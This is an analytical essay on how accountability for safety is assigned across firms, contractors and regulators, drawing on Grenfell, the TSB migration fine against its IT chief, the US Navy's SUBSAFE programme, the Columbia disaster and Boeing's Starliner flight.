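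Despite these mistaken beliefs, the Inquiry judged each firm by what a reasonably competent firm in its position would have done. It found that all of them had fallen short and that Studio E bore a very significant degree of responsibility. It also found that Studio E, Rydon and Harley had been casual about their contracts and had not properly understood the duties they had accepted. The contracts already assigned much of the responsibility, so a clearer chart of who was responsible for what would have helped only if people had read it.

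A named coordinator for fire safety might still have failed. The Inquiry found that Arconic, which made the panels, had deliberately concealed how dangerous they could be, and that two insulation manufacturers had misled the market. But the coordinator could at least have asked for Exova's final report and refused to let the cladding go up without it. The project manager would also have known who to send the email to.

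### The accountable person

The Building Safety Act 2022 places the duty on an accountable person, who either owns a building's common parts, such as the structure, outer walls and corridors, or has a legal obligation to repair them. This is usually a company, council or housing association. A managing agent who only works for the owner does not qualify. The duty applies to occupied residential buildings in England that are at least 18 metres or seven storeys high and contain at least two homes.

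Many towers have several owners. Suppose a property company owns a tower's structure and exterior, while a housing association leases four floors, including their corridors. Both are accountable persons, each for its own part. The property company is also the principal accountable person, because it owns the structure and exterior. A tribunal can decide who holds either position if it is unclear.

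Each accountable person must assess the risks of fire spread and structural failure in its part of the building and take all reasonable steps to control them. The principal accountable person must also register the building and write a report on how the owners manage those risks. The owners must cooperate and share information, but the principal accountable person cannot simply order the housing association to replace a corridor door. If cooperation fails, the Building Safety Regulator can issue a compliance notice. Ignoring the duties can be a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison in serious cases, and directors can be personally liable if they consented to the offence or caused it by neglect.

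An owner has more of the four powers than a planning supervisor did. It can inspect the common parts, hire contractors and pay for repairs, although it may need a court order to enter a flat. But not every owner is well placed to do the work. Some owners are companies with hardly any staff, and in some blocks the accountable person is a residents' company whose directors are unpaid neighbours. A tribunal can appoint a manager to run a block in place of a bad landlord, but the same order cannot transfer the landlord's building-safety duties to that manager.

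The original bill would also have required a named building safety manager for each building. The government dropped the requirement in 2022 after objections that leaseholders would have to pay for the post. An owner may still hire such a manager but remains accountable.

For new buildings and major works, regulations that took effect in October 2023 created the roles of principal designer and principal contractor for compliance with the Building Regulations, which closed the gap that Grenfell had exposed. On tall residential buildings, work cannot start until the regulator approves the design, so the regulator can stop a project. But by 2025, approvals that should have taken 12 weeks were often taking many months, and developers complained that the regulator was holding up new homes. The government responded with new leadership and a faster process. In January 2026 it moved the regulator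 out of HSE into a separate body, as a step towards a single regulator for construction.

The Inquiry also wanted individuals to put their names to the work. It recommended that, before construction of a tall residential building starts, a senior manager of the principal designer state that the firm has taken all reasonable steps to make the design safe. A director or senior manager of the principal contractor would personally undertake to take reasonable care over the finished building. In February 2025 the government said it would act on all 58 recommendations, though it accepted nine only in principle. QinetiQ's representative signed off the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports, so the regulator would need to ask each signatory what they had checked.

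## A bank executive fined over a supplier's work: TSB

British bank regulators already question senior people about what they checked before signing. In April 2023 one regulator fined Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the high-street bank TSB, £81,620 over a computer migration that another company had carried out. Banks call the risk of loss from failed systems or processes operational risk. Customers lost access to their accounts, but no lives were at stake and TSB could compensate people afterwards, so the case is much less grave than the Nimrod or Grenfell disasters. It is still useful because the regulator explained in detail how it judged one named person's oversight of a supplier.

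### Who answers for what in a British bank

Abarca's post fell under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which Parliament created after the 2008 financial crisis. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) traces the regime to a parliamentary commission. In 2013 the commission complained that senior bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or "hiding behind collective decision-making", and it argued that nobody is held responsible unless responsibility rests with an individual.

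The regime has covered banks since March 2016, and Parliament and the regulators later extended it to insurers and most other financial firms. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) run it. The PRA supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers, and the FCA supervises how firms treat customers and behave in markets.

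Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which lists the duties they answer for. The bank also keeps a management responsibilities map, which shows how those duties fit together across the firm. The map is much like a RACI chart, but the regulators see it and can hold people to it. The bank must always assign certain duties to a senior manager, including its compliance with the rules on outsourcing. So although a bank can hire a contractor for almost anything, one of its senior managers has to answer for how it manages that contractor.

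### Who has to prove what

Under the "duty of responsibility", a regulator can penalise a senior manager when the firm breaks a rule. *Part V Performance of Regulated Activities*, the relevant part of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, sets four conditions:

1. The person was a senior manager at the time.
2. The firm broke a relevant requirement.
3. The person was responsible for managing the activity in which the breach occurred.
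4. The person did not take the steps that one could reasonably expect of someone in that position to avoid the breach.

The fourth condition originally put the burden of proof on managers. Under *Part 4 Conduct of persons working in financial services sector*, from the 2013 Act that created the regime, a manager was guilty unless they satisfied the regulator that they had taken reasonable steps. Mondaq's *Individual accountability* describes the government's decision to move the burden to the regulator, and Parliament made the change in 2016. A regulator now has to work out what a reasonable manager would have done and show that this one fell short. This is more favourable to managers than the American doctrine under which John Park was convicted, where an officer who claims to have been powerless must first produce some evidence of it.

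Regulators can also act against a senior manager who breaks a conduct rule, which Better Regulation lists as a separate ground for a finding of misconduct. The PRA used this ground against Abarca. Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2 requires managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulation, so his case also depended on whether he had taken reasonable steps. Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action* explains that a manager breaks the rule only by acting "outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in that position. A manager can therefore make a choice that turns out badly, or that a better manager would not have made, without breaking the rule.

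In 2015 CMS Law-Now's *Investigations and enforcement column* predicted that clear statements of responsibilities would make it hard for managers to deny that something was their job, and that disputes would instead be about whether they had taken reasonable steps. Abarca's case largely fit that prediction.

### The move to a new platform

TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds's computer platform, which its contract allowed until 2024. In March 2015 the Spanish bank Sabadell made a takeover bid for TSB, expecting to save money by moving it onto Sabadell's technology by the end of 2017. TSB then hired two Sabadell subsidiaries, together known as SABIS, to design, build and run a British version of Sabadell's platform.

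SABIS relied on 85 subcontractors, 11 of them suppliers of critical or important services. SABIS was responsible to TSB for their work, but TSB had no contracts with them. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) to the bank, SABIS had never managed a large number of British subcontractors, and TSB had little experience of overseeing suppliers on a project of this size. Neither weakness appeared explicitly on TSB's list of 22 risks to the programme, which stayed the same until the programme ended.

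TSB planned to move its customers on 5 November 2017, a date it later admitted had been "deliberately ambitious" and "based on very little information". In September it postponed the move. Almost a month before its board approved a new plan, TSB told the public that the move would happen in early 2018. The new plan contained 15 principles meant to reduce risk, mostly through testing, but the work soon fell behind again. In January 2018 the bank's risk team warned that an April move would mean departing from three of those principles.

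Testers also skipped an important test that TSB had planned, of the platform's two data centres running together. The platform used both at once so that the bank could keep going if one failed. In the last few weeks SABIS proposed testing only one, and TSB's IT staff agreed informally. They kept no record of the decision and did not refer it to a more senior committee, because they regarded it as a technical matter that carried no risk.

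The bank moved its customers over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data arrived intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and all 550 branches had problems. Faults in how the two data centres were set up to work together caused some of the failed sessions on the app and website. TSB could not go back to Lloyds's platform. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and the bank did not fix the last problems until December.

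In December 2022 the FCA fined TSB £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million. The Bank of England said the fines would have totalled £69.5 million without a 30 percent discount for settling. Technology's Legal Edge's *Managing migration and go-live risk* (2023) puts the redress paid to customers at about £32.7 million. Finextra's *TSB fined £48.6 million over operational resilience failures* puts the total cost at £366 million and adds that the chief executive lost his job.

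### One paragraph in a 972-page memo

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) to Abarca starts from the statement of responsibilities he had agreed to, which covered TSB's information technology and the design and management of the migration. He shared responsibility for the outsourcing rules with another senior manager, but he was responsible for the relationship with SABIS. TSB's risk register also named him as the owner of the risk that the migration would cause "operational instability".

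On 5 April 2018, SABIS sent him a letter about its readiness, in reply to a request for "comfort" that the platform would perform as promised. SABIS wrote that some tests were unfinished but that "we feel comfortable that we will not find any cause for concern". It had asked its four most critical subcontractors to confirm their own readiness only the day before. Three had replied by the time it sent the letter, and the fourth replied on 10 April. All but one of the subcontractors mentioned tasks or tests still to do.

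TSB's executives each signed a statement for the board that their department was ready. The statements were identical, except that Abarca's had an extra paragraph in which he stated that SABIS had confirmed it would be ready and concluded, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The paragraph went to the board in a 972-page memo, but the letter from SABIS did not, so the directors had to rely on Abarca's statement that the supplier was ready.

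The table compares what Abarca did with what the PRA thought he should have done.

| Issue | What Abarca did | What the PRA expected |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in services that moved to the platform early, such as cash machines | Helped write an October 2017 report on them | Have TSB formally reassess whether SABIS could do the rest of the job |
| The subcontractors' readiness | Relied on their confirmations to SABIS and on contracts that met the rules | Find out whether SABIS had tested and challenged what they said |
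| SABIS's readiness | Obtained the letter of 5 April | Get further formal assurance about the unfinished tests and tasks |
| Advice to the board | Vouched for SABIS in one paragraph | Investigate or challenge the letter before relying on it |

He also chaired the committee that oversaw the migration, presented the 15 principles to the board and played a large part in the 2017 postponement. TSB's staff talked to SABIS and the critical subcontractors throughout the final weeks. The PRA did not dismiss these steps as a sham, but it objected that he had passed on a forecast as if it were a finding on the most important question, which was whether the supplier was ready.

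### What the fine was for

The PRA did not hold Abarca to account for SABIS's errors as such, or find that he had caused the configuration, capacity and coding faults that brought the services down. His listed failings do not include the decision to test only one data centre, although staff in his own department made it. The PRA also did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless, or had deliberately broken the rules. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* makes the similar point that the findings concerned Abarca's own conduct, so the case did not settle whether a senior manager might be liable for failings by the people below them.

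The PRA based the fine on Abarca's pay from TSB, which was £777,356.86 in the tax year before the migration. It took 15 percent of that to reflect the seriousness of the breach, which gave £116,600. It added nothing to recover profits because he had made none from the breach. The PRA considered his cooperation and clean record but did not reduce the figure for them, and it saw no need to increase the figure to deter others. A 30 percent discount for settling brought the fine down to £81,620, a little over five weeks' pay.

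The PRA looked at Abarca's conduct to decide whether he had broken the rule, then based the size of the fine partly on the outcome. Its reasons for choosing 15 percent included the number of customers affected and the eight months of disruption. Considering conduct first and the outcome second is sensible, provided the conduct did contribute to the outcome.

The PRA said that Abarca's failings contributed significantly to the disruption, but this is the least convincing part of its notice. SABIS finished its remaining tests on 17 April, the day before the board met, and an updated letter might have been just as confident as the first. Asking for a list of everything SABIS had not tested would have been more likely to expose the data centre problem. Technology's Legal Edge warns that hindsight makes this sort of analysis much easier. Because Abarca settled, no tribunal has tested the PRA's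 reasoning.

### Was it fair to blame the customer's executive?

Abarca did not run SABIS during the migration. SABIS belonged to Sabadell, which also owned TSB and had bought the bank partly for the savings the project would bring. An executive can threaten to take work away from an independent contractor, but that threat would have meant little here because Sabadell owned both companies and wanted those savings. Any further delay would have disappointed Sabadell as well as the public.

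The PRA accepted that TSB and SABIS had largely the same commercial interests, but its outsourcing rules apply equally to suppliers inside and outside a firm's group. It found that TSB had relied on SABIS too much because the two were related. This seems right, because common ownership is a reason to believe that a supplier wants the project to succeed, but not that it has finished its tests.

Abarca was also unusually well placed to ask questions. Until he joined TSB in October 2015 he had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company, and he had begun designing the migration while still at Sabadell. In February 2016 he co-wrote the memo that recommended Sabadell's platform over a copy of Lloyds's. But his background may have made it harder for him to doubt his former colleagues, and the board may have trusted him more because he knew them. In its notice to the bank, the PRA advised firms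 not to concentrate expertise about an outsourced project in one person.

It is less clear how far he could have delayed the move. Going by the public record, he did not have the power to stop it alone. The board considered the memo on 18 April, a sub-committee authorised the migration on the 19th, and a team of executives started it on the 20th. He might also have needed his colleagues' support for extra testing, because an executive committee he sat on decided investment priorities.

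But he had already helped to bring about one postponement, and in April 2018 he was the only executive vouching for SABIS. He could have asked SABIS for better evidence without anyone's permission. He could have attached the letter to his statement and pointed out the unfinished work, or declined to write the paragraph. The board could still have gone ahead, but few boards would do so lightly knowing that the person in charge of the supplier would not vouch for it.

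TSB also had time to wait. It had the right to choose a copy of Lloyds's platform until March 2019, and gave up that right only when it served notice on Lloyds on 12 April, a week after the SABIS letter arrived.

The objection that Abarca lacked control is therefore weak. He did not command SABIS or its 85 subcontractors, but he had enough access and influence that it was fair to hold him accountable for the quality of the assurance he gave. It would have been unfair to hold him solely responsible for the board's decision to go ahead or for a coding error in a subcontractor's office. The PRA did neither, and it had fined the bank before it fined him.

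### Whether the regime changes behaviour

When the PRA evaluated the regime in 2020, 94 percent of the senior managers and 96 percent of the firms it surveyed said the regime had meaningfully improved behaviour. Around 70 percent of the PRA's supervisors said it had helped them hold individuals to account. The PRA admitted that answers from firms it regulates should be read with caution. Reid added in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the sample covered fewer than 10 percent of the firms the PRA regulates.

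An independent survey of bank staff gives slightly better evidence. The Banking Standards Board asked employees whether senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58 percent in 2016 to 66 percent in 2019, but the range of staff surveyed also widened in that time, and nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the regime. On pay, the evaluation found nearly 400 events between 2014 and 2018 that led firms to cut somebody's bonus, but no sign that the regime made such cuts larger or more frequent.

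Few people have been penalised under the regime. Sheen, in *SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years*, reported that the FCA had opened 34 investigations and completed one successful action. By April 2022, according to Macfarlanes, the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers. The PRA had investigated 26 individuals between January 2016 and its evaluation, though the cases it had concluded mostly concerned older rules. Firms were also slow to discipline their own people. In about four and a half years, they notified the PRA of only 16 conduct-rule breaches by senior managers, across some 7,850 senior posts.

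Critics think these numbers show that the regime is weak, while the PRA says it uses the regime mainly to supervise firms rather than to punish people. Its supervisors increasingly ask a bank to name the manager who will fix a problem, which may do more good than a fine five years later. The low number of cases fits both views, since it could mean that managers are behaving better or that regulators find cases hard to prove. A fine of five weeks' pay is unlikely to frighten many executives, though the prospect of losing a career in banking probably would.

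There is also little evidence that managers become defensive. The evaluation found that early nervousness had faded, but some firms still worried that colleagues would play safe by hiring people who resembled their predecessors. Some had trouble recruiting technology specialists from outside finance, where people know less about the regime. That would be an unfortunate side effect, since a bank in TSB's position needs such specialists to question its suppliers. Judging people on process can also encourage flawless paperwork, and TSB's identical statements and 972-page memo may be examples.

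The PRA later took action against a Mr Hunter, who had served at various times as chief executive, head of risk and head of finance at Wyelands Bank. Linklaters' *New SMCR fine* says the bank had lent too much to connected borrowers. The PRA assessed his conduct in each role separately, and A&O Shearman's *Former chief executive of bank fined for failing to take reasonable steps* concludes that responsibility for failures of systems and controls will rarely rest with a single senior manager. A bank under this regime therefore has many owners, each with a written share of the work.

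### Halving the burden

The government, the FCA and the PRA now aim to halve the regime's regulatory burden. All three consulted on changes in July 2025. The FCA and PRA published their first changes on 22 April 2026, and most took effect two days later. The FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) lists adjustments to the rules on statements of responsibilities, responsibility maps and the category of senior manager to which Abarca belonged.

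Larger changes need an Act of Parliament. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) proposes to take the annual certification of staff below senior-manager level out of legislation, and to let firms fill some senior posts by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for its approval. People in those posts would still be senior managers with the same duties. Forvis Mazars' *PS26/6* (2026) reports that the King's Speech in May 2026 included a financial services bill to advance the reforms. The Treasury's list of reforms does not include a change to the reasonable-steps test.

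Some respondents to the consultation warned that having too few senior posts could leave gaps in accountability or overload the people who remained. The government also intends to repeal the detailed legal requirements for statements of responsibilities and let the regulators write their own. Regulators could probably shorten these statements without much harm, and little would be lost by dropping an annual certificate that everyone treats as a formality. They should be more careful with the part that records who is accountable for each major supplier. Without it, the PRA would have had to begin its case by arguing with Abarca and the colleague who shared the outsourcing duties about whose job it was to question SABIS.

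## Dividing safety authority on purpose: the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme and NASA

In British banks, the manager who has to finish a project may also be the one who tells the board it is ready. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, keeps those jobs apart. The person who controls a submarine's budget and schedule cannot decide what counts as safe. Another office decides that, and a third checks that everybody has followed the rules.

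The argument for dividing authority this way is that a safety owner can have too much of it as well as too little. If one person is responsible for the delivery date, interprets the technical evidence and checks the result, they can easily accept a weak argument, and nobody else has the authority to object. Group Captain Baber had much of this combined role on the Nimrod. The EU's code of practice for AI separates similar roles, but SUBSAFE also gives each role a veto.

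### The loss of the Thresher

The nuclear submarine Thresher sank off New England on 10 April 1963, during a deep test dive after months in a shipyard, killing all 129 people aboard. The navy never established the cause for certain. It believes a pipe joint in the engine room failed, seawater spray caused the reactor to shut down, and ice then blocked the air system that should have emptied the ballast tanks and brought the submarine up.

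Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. The shipyard had tested 145 of them with ultrasound, a new technique at the time, and found 14 percent substandard. If the others were similar, the submarine had more than 400 substandard joints. But the yard was testing only as many as it could without delaying the ship.

The navy set up SUBSAFE that December. In *Submarine Safety in the U. S. Navy*, Eccles (2013) gives its purpose as "maximum reasonable assurance" that the hull will keep the sea out and that the crew can control flooding and recover if it doesn't.

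### Three offices that can each say no

Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan described SUBSAFE to a congressional committee that was considering what NASA could learn from it (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, 2003). He ran ship design at the Naval Sea Systems Command, and his office was the authority for SUBSAFE's technical requirements. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT who treats SUBSAFE as a model for other industries, describes the programme's structure as a three-legged stool (*Engineering a Safer World*, 2011).

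| Office | Answers for | Can block | Cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme manager | Cost, schedule and quality of the submarines | Work that the programme cannot afford or does not need | Waive a technical requirement |
| Technical authority | The requirements and any exceptions to them | A design or repair that falls short | Trade safety for the delivery date |
| Safety and quality office | Running SUBSAFE and enforcing compliance | Certification when evidence is missing | Relax the requirements so that a submarine passes |

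Suppose a valve is late and the programme manager wants to fit one made of a different alloy. The technical authority decides whether that alloy is acceptable. If it is, the programme manager can use it, wait for the original or pay another supplier. The safety and quality office then checks that the valve in the submarine is one that the technical authority approved. The programme manager can weigh cost and time, but only among options that the technical authority has judged safe.

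The navy certifies a submarine on "objective quality evidence", meaning verifiable facts such as measurements and test records. It doesn't accept a shipyard's reputation as evidence, or good work that nobody recorded. Even after the submarine enters service, whenever workers open a certified system, they have to document what they did and show that they restored it properly.

Auditors check all this in two ways. A certification audit examines the evidence for one submarine before it goes to sea. A functional audit examines an organisation, such as a shipyard, and covers its management, technical work, quality assurance and control of materials. The navy's contracts require suppliers to provide records for critical parts, so an auditor can trace a casting back to the foundry that poured it.

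The records can be false, though. According to the US Justice Department, the head metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength and toughness results for at least 240 batches of submarine steel between 1985 and 2017. The foundry supplied both of the private shipyards that build the navy's nuclear submarines. A colleague noticed altered test cards in 2017. The metallurgist later pleaded guilty to fraud, and the foundry's owner, Bradken, paid $10.9 million. No hull is known to have failed, but the navy had to spend more on checks and maintenance. Separate authorities and audits had not exposed the fraud in three decades, because everyone who needed to know the steel's strength relied on the same falsified results.

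### A good record with several explanations

The navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. It has lost one at sea since then, the Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard and did not have SUBSAFE certification. According to the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), no certified submarine has been lost.

Pressure to keep ships at sea could weaken the early programme, as the case of the submarine Scorpion shows. According to an account reprinted in the Congressional Record (1999), Scorpion had received a reduced overhaul, and leaking valves limited it to 300 feet, 200 feet shallower than SUBSAFE's restriction for such boats. One officer warned that delaying the remaining work for another year could seriously harm the submarine's condition. After Scorpion sank, the navy told reporters that it had been in excellent mechanical condition.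 The cause of the loss is still disputed, so nobody can say that certification would have saved the crew.

The contrast in submarine losses before and after 1963 exaggerates what SUBSAFE achieved. Many of the early losses involved primitive boats or wartime conditions, and the rate had already fallen before 1963. Between the end of the Second World War and the Thresher accident, the navy lost two other submarines in service, Cochino in 1949 and Stickleback in 1958. Designs, training and navigation also improved after 1963.

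SUBSAFE also has a narrow scope, covering flooding and recovery from flooding, while separate programmes deal with the reactor and weapons. In 2012 a shipyard worker started a fire aboard the certified submarine Miami in dry dock, and the navy scrapped the vessel because repairs would have cost too much. The claim that no certified submarine has been lost is therefore true only of losses at sea.

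The navy also has advantages that many customers lack. Sea pressure doesn't change, and designs stay in service for decades, so engineers can turn experience into fixed requirements. The navy is the only American customer for nuclear submarines, and it keeps its own inspectors in the shipyards that build them. An organisation that buys a few days of work from a busy contractor, or whose product changes every few months, could copy SUBSAFE's structure without gaining the same control.

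Even so, the structure deserves some of the credit. It removes the weakness that limited the tests on Thresher's joints, because a programme manager can no longer decide alone that checking more joints would take too long.

### What the Columbia Board found

NASA was studying SUBSAFE when it lost the space shuttle Columbia. The NASA/Navy *NNBE Interim Report* (2002), completed about six weeks before the accident, mentions plans for NASA staff to observe a certification audit. A piece of insulating foam struck Columbia's left wing during launch in January 2003. The shuttle broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

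In its report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the safety offices supporting the shuttle programme depended largely on that programme for their funding, which weakened them as independent advisers. The head of safety at NASA headquarters set policy but did not run the safety work. In meetings, safety staff usually had less information and analytical capacity than the engineers whose conclusions they were meant to question, so they could either endorse those conclusions or argue against them from a weak position.

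The shuttle programme could also waive its own technical requirements. The Board counted 3,233 waivers for parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. More than a third of these waivers had gone ten years without review. The requirements did not allow the tank to shed foam onto the shuttle, but managers had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem because shuttles had survived them on earlier flights.

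From 1996, United Space Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, ran most of the shuttle's daily operations. NASA moved from "oversight", in which its own staff examined the work closely, towards "insight", in which they mainly monitored the contractor's performance. This saved money but gave NASA engineers less of the experience they needed to challenge a contractor's analysis.

During Columbia's flight, Boeing engineers assessed the foam strike with a computer tool designed for much smaller debris. NASA engineers wanted images of the wing, but managers did not pursue the request. The Board observed that the engineers in effect had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have required proof that it was safe. The manager who chaired the mission meetings also had duties on a later flight, which a serious foam problem could have delayed.

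The Board recommended an independent technical authority, modelled partly on SUBSAFE. The authority would set the shuttle's technical standards, have sole power to waive them, decide which events counted as abnormal and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The Board also wanted headquarters to have direct authority over the programme's safety staff.

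### How NASA changed the model

NASA first gave this authority to its chief engineer at headquarters, who delegated it to senior engineers called technical warrant holders, each responsible for a particular system or engineering subject. Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator in 2005, soon replaced that arrangement. Engineering authority now runs from the chief engineer through the directors and engineering departments of NASA's field centres, with separate lines of authority for safety and crew health.

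Griffin's version put the authority closer to engineers who had laboratories and staff. It may also have made the authority less independent, since centre directors want programmes to bring work to their centres. NASA tries to limit this problem by funding the technical authorities separately from the programmes they check.

NASA's rules now require several approvals to accept a serious remaining risk. The technical authorities must agree on the technical merits, the safety organisation must agree that any risk to people is acceptable, and the people who will take the risk, such as the astronauts, must consent. The programme manager then formally accepts the risk, so one person still makes the decision. Anyone who disagrees can appeal up the chain, ultimately to the administrator.

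An early test of NASA's divided safety authority came in June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after the Columbia accident. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching Discovery because foam might still come off parts of the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, decided to launch anyway, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely, but that doesn't prove he was right.

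Griffin could therefore overrule the two objections, but everyone knew who had objected, why, and that he had overruled them. If the crew had died, he could not have claimed that he had never been warned or that a committee had made the decision.

### Starliner: a vehicle that NASA did not own

NASA next had to apply its divided authority to spacecraft owned by contractors. In 2014 it awarded fixed-price contracts to Boeing, initially worth $4.2 billion, and SpaceX, worth $2.6 billion, for flights carrying astronauts to the space station.

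Boeing's Starliner first carried astronauts in June 2024. As it approached the International Space Station, five thrusters failed and the capsule could no longer move forward. The crew and flight controllers recovered four of them and docked. After weeks of argument, NASA sent Starliner back empty in September, and Suni Williams and Butch Wilmore came home on a SpaceX capsule the following March.

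NASA released a 312-page investigation report in February 2026 and, in announcing it, classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The Space Review's *We failed them* quotes the findings of the investigators, who interviewed 66 people about the organisational problems and named three root causes. NASA's "hands-off approach" early in the programme had left the agency with too little data and knowledge about the spacecraft. Boeing's engineering had let thrusters operate outside the conditions Boeing had qualified them for. And NASA's Commercial Crew Program had accepted more risk because it wanted two successful providers.

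The thrusters were a known weakness. Some had failed on both of Starliner's uncrewed flights, in 2019 and 2022, and ground tests before the first flight had shown that they might overheat. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the question. Boeing in turn relied on subcontractors "without sufficient oversight", according to the report as quoted by SpaceQ. NASA therefore depended mostly on Boeing for information about the parts it was certifying, and Boeing had not adequately supervised the firms that made them.

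NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, blamed the agency's "limited-touch" management for leaving it without the knowledge to certify Starliner confidently, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). But the contract doesn't fully explain the failure. The opinion blog Behind the Black's *NASA on Starliner* mocks the first root cause with the headline "Too much freedom caused the failure!" The criticism is partly fair, because SpaceX worked under the same commercial model and, according to Spaceflight Now's *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight* (2026), had by then launched 13 crewed flights for NASA.

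NASA also failed to use some of the access it had, so better inspection rights would have helped only if someone had been curious enough to use them. Its inspector general found that it never exercised its limited contractual right to Boeing's flight-simulator data, so it did not fully analyse the simulation failures. NASA OIG's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* attributes NASA's early overconfidence to Boeing's long experience in space. The Nimrod team similarly trusted an aircraft that had flown for 30 years.

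### Who could decide whether the crew came home on it

By 2024 NASA had technical authorities, a safety office and an appeals process. Yet during that year's Starliner flight, people were unsure who would make the biggest decision. The Space Review describes management meetings with no published agenda, which people felt they had to attend in case one of them settled how the crew would return. Some believed they had to show that Starliner was unsafe, rather than Boeing having to show that it was safe. The Columbia Board had criticised the same reversal of the burden of proof in 2003.

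NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises the agency and Congress, attributed much of the confusion to NASA not declaring a mishap or a "high visibility close call" soon after Starliner docked. According to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*, a declaration would have moved responsibility for the investigation up to NASA's safety office. Without one, the panel found, "risk ownership and the decision-making authority were unclear" for an excessive period.

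The Commercial Crew Program was at first allowed to investigate itself, according to Wattles (2026), in *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a ‘Type A mishap’*. Isaacman called that inconsistent with NASA's safety culture. It was also close to the arrangement the Columbia Board had tried to end, because a programme that wanted Starliner to succeed had a say in whether independent investigators would examine its failure. NASA took 21 months to classify the mishap, and the inspector general blamed ambiguous reporting rules for part of the delay.

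In the end NASA made the cautious decision to fly Starliner home empty, and the flight gave further support to that choice. A thruster on the crew capsule failed, leaving only one to control movement in that direction. The investigators concluded that if that thruster had also failed with astronauts aboard, the astronauts would have died. The argument over the decision was muddled and sometimes abusive despite the divided authority, but the people who doubted Starliner kept the crew off the return flight.

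They had less influence before the launch. In the five years before the crewed flight, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a scheduled launch date. A team that always expects to fly soon has little time to requalify a thruster, and any technical authority that objects seems to be causing the next delay.

Isaacman accepted that NASA bore a large share of the blame, saying, "We accepted the vehicle. We launched the crew to space." This is a good reply to the claim that a customer cannot be accountable for a contractor's work, because NASA could have refused to put people on board. It is less clear which individuals had to explain why NASA did not refuse. One employee told the investigators, 11 months after the events, that there had been "no accountability at all, from any organization". Isaacman promised "leadership accountability" and said the failures reached as high as the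 administrator at the time, but he gave few details about what that accountability would mean for anyone's job.

NASA's response includes returning from insight to oversight and moving some contractor posts back to civil servants, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026). However, the inspector general warned in June 2026 that staff shortages could impede oversight. According to a SpaceQ article on the safety panel's latest annual report, budget cuts will take NASA's staff to its smallest size since 1960, while service contracts make it less clear who is accountable for safety.

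The programme also still has a reason to favour Boeing, because NASA wants two providers. The inspector general questioned $127.9 million in payments to the company after finding that NASA had authorised flights too early. Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026) reports that no astronauts will fly on Starliner until 2028. The space station is due to retire in 2030.

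### Do separate vetoes bring back the problem of many hands?

Critics of divided authority can cite Starliner as a strong example. Several NASA offices had a say in safety, and each could assume that another would insist on a decision. With a single safety owner, the astronauts' families would at least have known whom to question. Adding a technical authority and a safety office to a programme could just add two more people who can say the decision was someone else's.

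But people can share work without having distinct powers. At Grenfell, each firm thought another was checking the materials, and no single firm's approval clearly settled the matter. Under SUBSAFE, the technical authority decides whether a design meets the requirements, and the safety office decides whether the evidence exists. The submarine needs both approvals, so neither can assume that the other has done its job. If either wrongly approves something, investigators know which office to ask.

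Separate checks can also catch more mistakes. If three people each miss one dangerous fault in five, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only one in 125. The benefit shrinks quickly when they rely on the same information. Every office could accept the Tacoma foundry's forged tests, and a second signature like QinetiQ's on the Nimrod adds no check. Everyone with a veto therefore needs their own evidence, which in practice means a budget and a right to inspect the contractor's work.

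Somebody also has to make the final decision, because a veto can prevent a launch but doesn't produce a plan for bringing two astronauts home. NASA's rules give that decision to the responsible manager, with appeals to more senior officials. The system worked roughly as intended in 2006, when Griffin overruled two named objectors. In 2024 the formal powers were still divided, but for weeks people did not know who would use them. NASA could have reduced the confusion, without taking away anyone's veto, by naming the decision-maker on the day Starliner docked.

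Vetoes can also cause needless delay, because a technical authority that does not answer for the schedule may refuse too readily. The navy can accept that on a submarine, where a bad joint may kill more than a hundred people, but it could be wasteful for a cheap, reversible test. Allowing appeals to someone senior is a reasonable safeguard, provided that person has to give written reasons and accept the risk by name, as the RAF now requires of a commander who flies outside an aircraft's safety case.
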